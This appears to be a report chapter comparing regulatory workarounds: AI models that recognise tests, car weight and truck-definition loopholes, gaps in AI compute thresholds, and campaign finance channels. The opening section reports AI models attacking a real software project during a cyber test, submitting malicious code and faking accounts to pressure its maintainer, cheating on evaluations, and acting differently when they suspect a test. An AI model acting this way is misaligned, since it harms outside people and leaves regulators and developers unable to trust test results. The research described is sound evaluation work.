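Much of the current evidence on models that recognise tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, and from the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute at the time ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models could do, including what criminals might use them for. This was the opposite of the carmakers' laboratory tests, where conditions were easier than on the road.

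In a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. After failing for some time, it attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, though no real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations.

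Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" simulated for the exercise. If that explained the attack, the model might have behaved well with people it knew to be real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run just before the attack, this time without internet access, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After a handful of edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

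Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their conduct was clear in just two of the five. Even so, a regulator who tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have judged it much too favorably.

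Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

To see how common such behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, to see why the models had not tried this in the other runs.

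| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
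| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom reflect different reasoning. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack.

The drop from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models may reflect better conduct, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, that is, of whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop is real improvement. In September 2026, Anthropic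 analyzed similar incidents, found that biased reasoning had become less common in its models over time, and suggested that changes in training were responsible. Suspicion of testing and changes in training could each explain part of the drop.

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32%, by contrast, may be too high, because the model might attack less often if it took the setting to be real. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses from its software tools were fabricated. The attacks still went against its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. The July incident strongly supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation.

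Developers now measure test recognition themselves. For its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. A judge scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a score of 6 or more means that this affected something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of conversations reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about what the effect was. The 43% could include many trivial changes or a few serious ones, and the model might have behaved better or worse. If a model behaved the same way regardless, its test results would still be reliable even if it recognised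 every test.

Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. Tests of ability have problems too. In July, the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

All these figures are quite uncertain. The model under investigation produces both the chains of thought and the answers to questions, and researchers have no sure way to check that either reflects what drives its behavior. AISI's scenarios also covered only cybersecurity, so the rates may not apply to other work.

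### How far the comparison with defeat devices goes

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test creates the same problem for a regulator as a Volkswagen diesel. It performs well on the test but worse in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. The regulator needs evidence from ordinary use, or from a test that the model cannot distinguish from it. The July incident was in effect an accidental test under real conditions, since part of what the model treated as an exercise was the real internet.

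The comparison does not extend to how the behavior arises. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, and investigators could find it and trace it to the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, partly because the abilities that make it useful also help it work out what situation it is in. An inspector then has no separate piece of code to find, and the results may mislead the developer as much as the regulator.

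Tests of an AI model can also make its conduct look either better or worse than it is. Volkswagen's software only made the cars look cleaner than they were, so a bad laboratory result would have been believable. A bad result from an AI model may be partly due to the model treating the setting as unreal, which gives its developer an excuse that Volkswagen did not have.

A road test is also much harder to run for AI. West Virginia's engineers could drive a diesel all day and measure its exhaust at little risk. The conduct that worries AI regulators most is rare, and it may be too dangerous to provoke on purpose outside a simulation.

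Test recognition that nobody intended is therefore closer to the Jersey City monitor than to Volkswagen. The figures are misleading whether or not anyone meant them to be, and intent would be hard to prove. Test recognition becomes a workaround once a developer knows that its model behaves better in tests and relies on the good results anyway. California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that hid what it knew about test recognition could be liable, while one that had never checked for it might have a defence.

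## Staying under a threshold or outside a definition

A firm can avoid stricter rules by keeping its product on the lenient side of a threshold, such as a weight or a quantity of computation, or just outside a definition, such as "passenger car" or "AI system". A small change to the product can greatly change what the law requires. The firm doesn't need the product to perform differently in testing than in use, as a carmaker does when it games a laboratory test.

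### How a threshold produces bunching

Japan's fuel-economy targets drop in steps as a car's weight rises, so heavier cars can use more fuel. In the early 2000s, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for one at 1,520. Each car's target counted towards the average its maker had to meet. The maker of a 1,500-kilogram car could therefore improve the engine or add 20 kilograms. Adding more than that would gain it nothing, and a 1,600-kilogram car already had the easier target. If carmakers respond to the steps, cars should cluster at or just above each weight where the target drops, which economists call bunching.

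Ito and Sallee measured this in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014 working paper, published in a journal in 2018), using government data on every model version on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the versions in each 10-kilogram weight group and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps. The curve estimates how many versions there would be at each weight if the steps gave nobody a reason to add any, so the excess at a step is the actual count minus the curve's estimate. This first estimate of the excess is too high, because the extra versions at a step are missing from the groups below it, which lowers the curve. The researchers therefore raised the curve below each step until its total matched the actual total. They also assumed that no car had moved up more than one step, which if anything understates the added weight.

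At the 1,520-kilogram step, there were 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted, or roughly 390 instead of 104. The versions that moved there gained an average of 115 kilograms. In 2009 the government brought in new steps, most at different weights, and the bunches moved to the new steps. This makes it very unlikely that the bunches had an innocent explanation, such as some weights being convenient for engineers.

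About 10% of versions on the market had gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. (The data count versions, not sales, so the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower.) Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the rule's aim. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the cost of that danger at $1 billion a year.

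The steps were meant to even out costs among carmakers, because a single target for all cars would have cost the makers of heavy cars much more to meet than the makers of light ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, when companies could not trade credits with each other, targets based on weight were more efficient than a single target, even after subtracting the harm from added weight. With trading, a single target would have evened out the costs better and given no company a reason to make a car heavier.

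Firms do not always change their size to get under a threshold. Among the studies that Ito and Sallee cite, Sneeringer and Key found evidence that American livestock farms shrank to qualify for milder federal rules. But Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found no evidence that firms changed their size to use the Clean Air Act's exemption for small firms. Those firms moved to counties with looser rules instead.

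### Cars that the law counts as trucks

American fuel-economy law has traditionally set an easier target for light trucks than for passenger cars, so carmakers have a reason to build cars that count as trucks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007), a vehicle qualified if, for example, it had an open cargo bed, or if its owner could create a flat floor by removing the seats with simple tools.

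Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small car with a retro look, qualified as a light truck under US fuel economy rules because it had a flat load floor and seats arranged much like a minivan's. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* explains that Chrysler could then count the car's good fuel economy towards the average for its light trucks. That left room to sell less efficient trucks. The government later tightened the definition of a light truck, starting with model year 2011. The US Department of Energy listed the vehicles likely to be reclassified as cars, which had made up about 6% of all light vehicles sold in the 2008 model year.

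The argument over where to draw the line between cars and trucks continues. In December 2025, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, proposed another reclassification in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025). In its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, asked for more time to adjust. Carmakers plan their models years ahead around a definition, so changing it is expensive even when the loophole is obvious.

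Ford went further than Chrysler, over a different rule. Importers of cargo vans pay a duty of 25%, while importers of passenger vehicles pay 2.5%. From 2009, Ford shipped its Transit Connect vans from Turkey to the United States with a second row of seats. The Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) describes what happened after the vans had cleared customs but before they left the port. Workers unbolted the back seats, fixed a steel panel over the space for passengers' feet, and recycled the seats or threw them away. Buyers received a two-seat cargo van. Ford had meanwhile been making the seats cheaper, leaving out the headrests and covering them in a different fabric from the front seats. (Yew and colleagues tell this story about Chrysler, but the court record shows that it was Ford.)

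US Customs ruled in 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles. In 2017 a trade court disagreed, finding that Ford had engaged in legitimate "tariff engineering", or designing a product to fit a category with a lower duty. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2019. The lower duty applies to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges held that these words required the trade court to consider how Ford intended the vans to be used. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, which covered hundreds of thousands of vans and included an allegation that Ford had understated the value of some. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* calls the back seats a sham, but adds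 that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) stresses that tariff engineering, or designing a product to earn a lower duty, remains lawful. Ford lost because the definition in its case referred to a purpose, and the seats served no purpose beyond passing the customs inspection. The PT Cruiser's flat floor was a real and permanent feature, which was all the truck definition required.

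### Why AI laws count computation

The main AI laws use training compute to determine which models or developers they regulate. In the thresholds, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP for frontier developers; over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | In force |
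| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, after amendments in 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Legislators chose compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities because researchers had found "scaling laws", which show that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developer trains it with more compute and data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that a regulator could therefore roughly predict what a new model would be able to do from the compute and data used to train it. Large training runs are also easier to notice because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $100 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level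 spares universities and small companies.

No other proxy for a model's dangerous abilities has all the advantages of training compute. A developer can calculate compute before training, and the EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Regulators can't measure the abilities themselves until the model exists, and even then testers disagree about how to do it.

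But if developers know in advance, they can aim to finish just below the threshold, much as Japanese carmakers aimed for 1,520 kilograms and Nvidia redesigned chips to fit American export limits. It would be hard to tell from the statistics whether any AI developer has done this, because there are few models and the data on them are incomplete. Ito and Sallee had data on more than a thousand car model versions a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available AI models were over 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and outsiders have to estimate the compute of many models because their developers do not publish it.

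### What the count leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to its official training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several of these methods. Developers use all of them as ordinary engineering techniques, for good commercial reasons, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that anyone had used them to avoid a law.

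Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on which stages of training count. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and another 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. Neither stage reaches a threshold of 10^26, but together they exceed it. The American executive order did not make clear whether to add them up. The EU AI Act does add them, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning.

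Counting all fine-tuning would mean tracking a large number of minor modifications. By the end of 2024, a single website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and most fine-tuning used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They based this on a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Measured errors vary randomly by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before it is clearly real. Cutting the error by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

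This was a reasonable cut-off when fine-tuning was a small finishing step. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) cites estimates that later stages of training used 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, a share expected to grow. It also lists questions a legal definition would have to settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a regulated model invents a more efficient design, should the law also cover a smaller model with that design?

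Distillation is a second gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can cut the necessary compute by up to a factor of ten. A model that would otherwise need 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, could then need only half the threshold. The estimate is loose because it relies partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and in one experiment they examine, the best distilled models saved only 60% of the compute. In early 2025 they found that the AI Act did not address such reuse. The gap matters less under SB 53 if the same company trained the teacher, because training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP makes the company a frontier developer, even if it uses that model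 only internally.

### Moving the work from training to use

Inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training, does not count towards the EU's threshold or California's. But a model that works longer on a question often gives a better answer, for instance by writing hundreds of solutions and picking the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about 99% of a model's training compute. A developer who wants the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could instead train one with 10^24 FLOP and use 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on each question. The model would then fall below both the EU threshold, by a factor of 10, and California's, by a factor of 100.

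This makes each answer more expensive for the developer. The normal inference compute of a well-proportioned model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so the large model would normally use about 10 times as much per answer as the small one. The small model, using 100 to 1,000 times its normal compute, would therefore use 10 to 100 times as much per answer as the large one. That would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the extra cost would be small for someone who wants only a few very good answers, which may be all that a person planning an attack needs.

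The estimate comes from work that Villalobos published with David Atkinson in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, so the trade-off may well have changed. It also varies by task. For most tasks, the reduction in training compute levels off at about 100-fold, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't give a new estimate, but they judged in 2025 that inference compute and the reasoning techniques built on it were contributing about as much to the abilities of frontier models as training compute was.

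A model can stay below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models at coding. OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to build a small, cheap model that was good at coding even without the bill.

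### Three ways around the EU AI Act

The AI Act has many boundaries besides the compute threshold. Yew and colleagues sort the possible ways around the Act into three tiers, by how much of it still applies to a firm that uses them.

- **Scope.** The firm argues that the Act does not apply at all. The Act covers "machine-based" systems with some autonomy, so a company could have its software merely advise an employee, who nearly always follows the advice, and then claim that a human makes the decisions.
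- **Exemptions.** The firm accepts that the Act covers AI like its own, but claims an exception. The Act exempts many systems released under a free and open-source licence without fully defining one. A company could publish a model but withhold the documentation that others would need to make good use of it.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts regulation but aims for a lighter category. Much educational software counts as high-risk, so a company could present its product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to find useful.

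Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for a single system and add as much as 17% to development costs. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Together, these costs and fines make avoidance more attractive than either compliance or evasion, as they did for the invented firm under a precise rule.

These tactics were mostly hypothetical in 2025, but there are precedents under older laws. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed companies used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. In a case closer to AI, Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to its facial recognition because the processing happened on remote servers. The court refused to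 dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

Courts could treat some of these tactics the way the Federal Circuit treated Ford's back seats. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it serves much the same purpose as a seat that nobody will sit in. The open-source example would be harder to challenge, because the company really has released something and the Act sets few requirements for how useful it must be.

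### Too many models above the line

Far more models are crossing the EU threshold than legislators had in mind, and in 2026 this is a more visible problem than loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Kumar and Manning counted about 30 a few months later. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

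Kumar and Manning expected this. They projected how much compute the world would spend on training and how developers would divide it between large and small models. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. Some of these would fall outside the EU's rules because their developers will never offer them in Europe. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models and probably misses many of the smaller ones.

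If a threshold covers too many models, regulators with few technical staff have to spread their attention over dozens that are no longer near the frontier, and smaller companies take on duties meant for the largest. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful new models will probably exceed any threshold set today. Models escaping regulation is therefore a bigger concern with small, efficient models some way behind the frontier than with the leading companies' flagship models.

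### Better counting and moving thresholds

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes to close these gaps with stricter accounting. A developer would have to count all the money and compute it used on a project, including on teacher models, synthetic data and abandoned versions, and submit an itemised report for auditors to check. It could leave out open models and data that it got for free from others, but not a half-finished model that it had published itself within the past six months. The law would also set a separate threshold for cost, because a developer that replaces human-written text with machine-generated text spends less money but uses more compute.

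Casper and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of misleading accounting. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. They say the company had improved V3 considerably by distilling another of its models, R1, and left out R1's cost. DeepSeek's figure broke no rule, but a developer could leave compute out of its reports to a regulator in the same way.

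Casper and colleagues admit that grey areas will remain. A company's basic research may feed into many models, and no formula can determine how much of it belongs to each. They would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that the threshold does not discourage it, but companies could relabel ordinary improvements as safety work. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that auditing all this would cost companies and regulators a great deal without in itself making anyone safer. Better accounting also cannot capture the shift from training to use, because most inference takes place after development has finished.

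Regularly updating the threshold would limit the number of models above it. One option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. But a relative threshold would make it harder for developers to plan, since their obligations could depend on a competitor's training run.

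Raising the threshold has a more basic drawback, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which Dean Ball wrote for the newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after SB 1047 was vetoed, notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match it on key benchmarks. The article gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters. If GPT-4's abilities justified regulation in 2023, a rising threshold would soon exempt models with the same abilities. That is defensible if the law targets new and poorly understood risks at the frontier, but it is a serious weakness if the law targets a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

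### Designation, and regulating the developer

Under the AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk because of what it can do, even if its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This adds a standard to the rule, and makes it pointless to stop just short of the threshold if the Commission is paying attention.

Caputo doubts that designation can do much on its own. It works when a few well-known companies build all the most capable models, because officials can examine each new release. With many more developers, the Commission would not have the staff to assess every candidate and would in practice rely on the numerical threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if regulation depends on test results, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring heavier duties. The public currently relies heavily on developers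 to do this testing.

One proposal is to regulate the company instead of the model. Its sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. Companies change more slowly than models, so the threshold would need fewer updates. The law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, and a company could not escape it by moving work from training to inference. Regulators could also address risks that do not come from any single model, such as poor security around a valuable algorithm, or two models that are dangerous only when used together.

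A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to spot, because there are only a handful of firms at the frontier. But companies can still get around a precise test of control, as some British companies did in the 1980s to keep subsidiaries' debts out of their accounts, so a law with a spending threshold would need a broad test.

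SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It uses compute to define who is a frontier developer, and revenue, including that of affiliated companies, to determine who faces the strictest duties. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could therefore train one of the most powerful models in the world and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. A threshold based on spending would close this gap.

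The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI, and argue that the largest developers would need special oversight in any case. Strict controls on who may own or use capable models might become necessary, but they warn that such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

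## Moving money or activity into an unregulated channel

American campaign finance law has the longest record of people moving to channels that a rule does not cover. Congress has repeatedly restricted large political donations since 1974, and donors have kept finding other ways to spend the money, sometimes with the help of the courts. AI laws that apply only once a company releases a model leave a similar route open, because the company can still use an unreleased model internally.

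### From the 1974 limits to super PACs

In the early 1970s, President Nixon's administration decided not to raise price supports for milk. Nixon changed his mind after meeting dairy industry leaders, but before he announced the increase, he had his aides tell them to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign. Justice Elena Kagan recounts this in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). After this and other scandals, Congress amended the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974. It barred donors from giving a candidate more than $1,000 per election, and limited both what candidates could spend and what anyone else could spend independently to help them.

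In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the limits on contributions but struck down the limits on spending. The justices reasoned that a large gift to a candidate might buy a favour, whereas a limit on spending was a limit on speech. Candidates could therefore spend as much as they could raise, but could only raise it in small amounts. Issacharoff and Karlan argue in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999) that this made candidates obsessed with fundraising. It also meant that anyone who wanted to spend more than $1,000 on a candidate had to do so by some means other than a direct contribution.

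From the late 1970s, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) let political parties raise money outside the federal limits for state elections and for general work such as registering voters. Corporations and unions could not give their own funds to federal candidates, but they could give this "soft money" to parties. By the 2000 and 2002 elections, the national parties were raising about $500 million of it per two-year cycle, and much of it paid for advertising that helped their federal candidates.

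Issue advertisements were another route. In *Buckley*, the Court had read the law to cover independent spending only if it expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate. The law therefore did not cover an advertisement that attacked a senator's record and ended by asking viewers to phone the senator's office. Interest groups could pay for such advertisements without limit, and usually without naming their donors.

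Congress tried to close both routes in 2002 with the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act. The act banned the national parties from raising soft money and barred corporations and unions from paying for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate shortly before an election. Some large donors then turned to "527 groups", named after a section of the tax code. These groups accepted unlimited donations on the theory that they were not political committees under election law. The FEC later rejected that theory for several of them. One of the largest, America Coming Together, agreed in 2007 to pay $775,000, almost three years after the election it had tried to influence.

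In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that corporations and unions may spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court held that groups that only spend independently may also accept unlimited donations. These groups, called super PACs (political action committees), must disclose their donors and may not coordinate their spending with a candidate.

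The courts and the FEC opened several of these routes, so donors outwitting Congress is only part of the history. Outside spending grew enormously after 2010, but much of that growth followed the end of a ban. It shows that people wanted to spend more than the law had allowed, but not that the limits on gifts to candidates had pushed money into outside spending.

### How far may a government go to prevent workarounds?

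Political parties can spend without limit on their own, but until 2026 they could spend only modest sums in coordination with a candidate. For most House candidates, a national party committee could spend $65,300. The Supreme Court upheld these limits in 2001 because they stopped donors from using a party to pass money to a candidate. On 30 June 2026, it overruled that decision by six votes to three and struck down the limits. The federal government had stopped defending the limits, so the Court had appointed a lawyer to do so.

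Both sides agreed that the government may cap gifts to candidates and act against people who get around the cap. They disagreed about whether the government may also restrict a party's ordinary campaigning because some donors could exploit it.

Kagan describes the route that worried her step by step. A donor may give a presidential candidate $7,000, counting both the primary and the general election. The same donor may give $44,300 to the party's national committee and $10,000 to each of its 50 state committees. The candidate and the committees can set up a joint fundraising committee, which accepts a single cheque for the total:

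$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300

The joint committee divides the money according to the limits. Most state parties then pass their share to the national committee, sometimes on the same day. The law doesn't limit these transfers. Before the ruling, the national committee could use very little of this money to pay the candidate's bills. Now it can pay for all the candidate's advertising, polling, rent and catering. A donor who may give only $7,000 directly to the candidate can therefore supply almost 79 times as much.

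Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, replied that narrower rules already deal with the problem. If a donor "earmarks" a gift to a party for a particular candidate, the law counts it as a gift to that candidate. Parties and candidates must also disclose what they receive and spend, so officials can investigate suspicious payments. A donor who only hopes that the party will help a favourite candidate has given up control of the money, and the majority did not consider that hope corrupt. It added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that no evidence of corruption in this way had emerged.

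The majority objected to adding one precaution on top of another. Most contributions are not bribes, so the cap on gifts to candidates is itself a precaution. The earmarking and disclosure rules protect that cap, and the limits on coordinated spending added another layer, which restricted every party's speech to stop a few donors.

Kagan answered that the route works without any earmarking. A candidate could promise to vote for a subsidy if a donor gave to the joint committee, and the donor could write the cheque without saying where the money should go. Disclosure would reveal the size of the gift but not the bargain. She also thought the Court had a poor record of predicting what donors would do. In 2014 it struck down an overall cap on what one person could give to all candidates and parties, and dismissed the idea of a $500,000 cheque to a joint committee as "divorced from reality". In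 2024 Kamala Harris's joint committee included 50 state party committees and Donald Trump's included 48, and both received cheques from donors who gave the parties the maximum.

The earmarking rule targets evasion, where a donor secretly tells the party what to do with the money. Kagan was more concerned with avoidance, where the donor doesn't need to give instructions. The majority thought a donor who gives no instructions and makes no bargain has not circumvented anything. Kagan argued that the cap was also meant to remove the temptation to bargain, and that allowing a gift of $551,300 restores that temptation.

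The states' experience gives the majority some support, but corrupt bargains are secret, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Part of Kagan's prediction will be easier to check, because future filings will show how much of the money from joint committees the parties spend on candidates' bills.

The ruling rests on the constitutional protection of political speech. A legislature that wants to stop carmakers from relabelling cars as trucks doesn't have to show that its rule restricts as little speech as possible. Even in campaign finance, the Court left in place the limits on coordination between candidates and outside groups.

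### The hydraulic thesis

Issacharoff and Karlan compare political money to water, because it has to go somewhere and is part of a larger system. People spend money on politics because they care about the outcome and think spending improves their chances of getting the one they want. A contribution limit doesn't change that motive or that belief, so they will keep looking for ways to spend and will favour whichever legal method works best.

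Issacharoff and Karlan therefore predict that as reformers extend the rules, money will move to channels the rules don't yet cover. If the law limits gifts to candidates, the money will go to parties. If it also limits parties, the money will go to independent groups, and if it limits those, rich people and organisations can publish newspapers that favour their candidates. In Wisconsin, for example, independent spending rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in 1994.

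They also argue that money becomes less accountable as it moves from candidates and parties to outside groups. Candidates have to take positions on many issues, and parties have to hold a coalition together, so both have reasons to resist a donor's more extreme demands. A single-issue group has no such reason, and voters cannot remove it from office and may not even know who is behind it. One of the article's examples is the "Coalition for Family Safety", which trial lawyers financed to oppose limits on lawsuits.

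If this is right, the displacement share understates the damage. Suppose a limit removes $100 million from candidates' campaigns and $60 million of it reappears in groups where each dollar does twice as much harm. The displacement share is 60%, but the harm from this money has risen by a fifth.

The article also contains evidence that money does not move freely from one channel to another. Donors are reluctant to spend independently, because their advertisements may annoy the candidate they want to help and will certainly annoy the opponent. A limit on direct gifts therefore makes influence more expensive even if donors can spend the money another way. Minnesota's 1998 election for governor had strict spending limits, publicly funded debates and no independent spending, and Jesse Ventura won as a third-party candidate. Issacharoff and Karlan expect well-funded groups to learn from this and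 spend independently in future.

The thesis is hard to disprove if the money can reappear anywhere and at any time, because a researcher who does not find it in one place may have looked in the wrong one. To test it usefully, researchers have to look at a particular channel soon after a rule changes.

### Testing it on companies

*Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) tests whether limits on campaign contributions push money into lobbying. An American company can run a political action committee (PAC) that collects donations for candidates from its managers, employees and shareholders. During the study period, a PAC could give each candidate up to $10,000 per two-year election cycle. Lobbying has no such cap, so a company that wants more influence than $10,000 will buy can hire more lobbyists.

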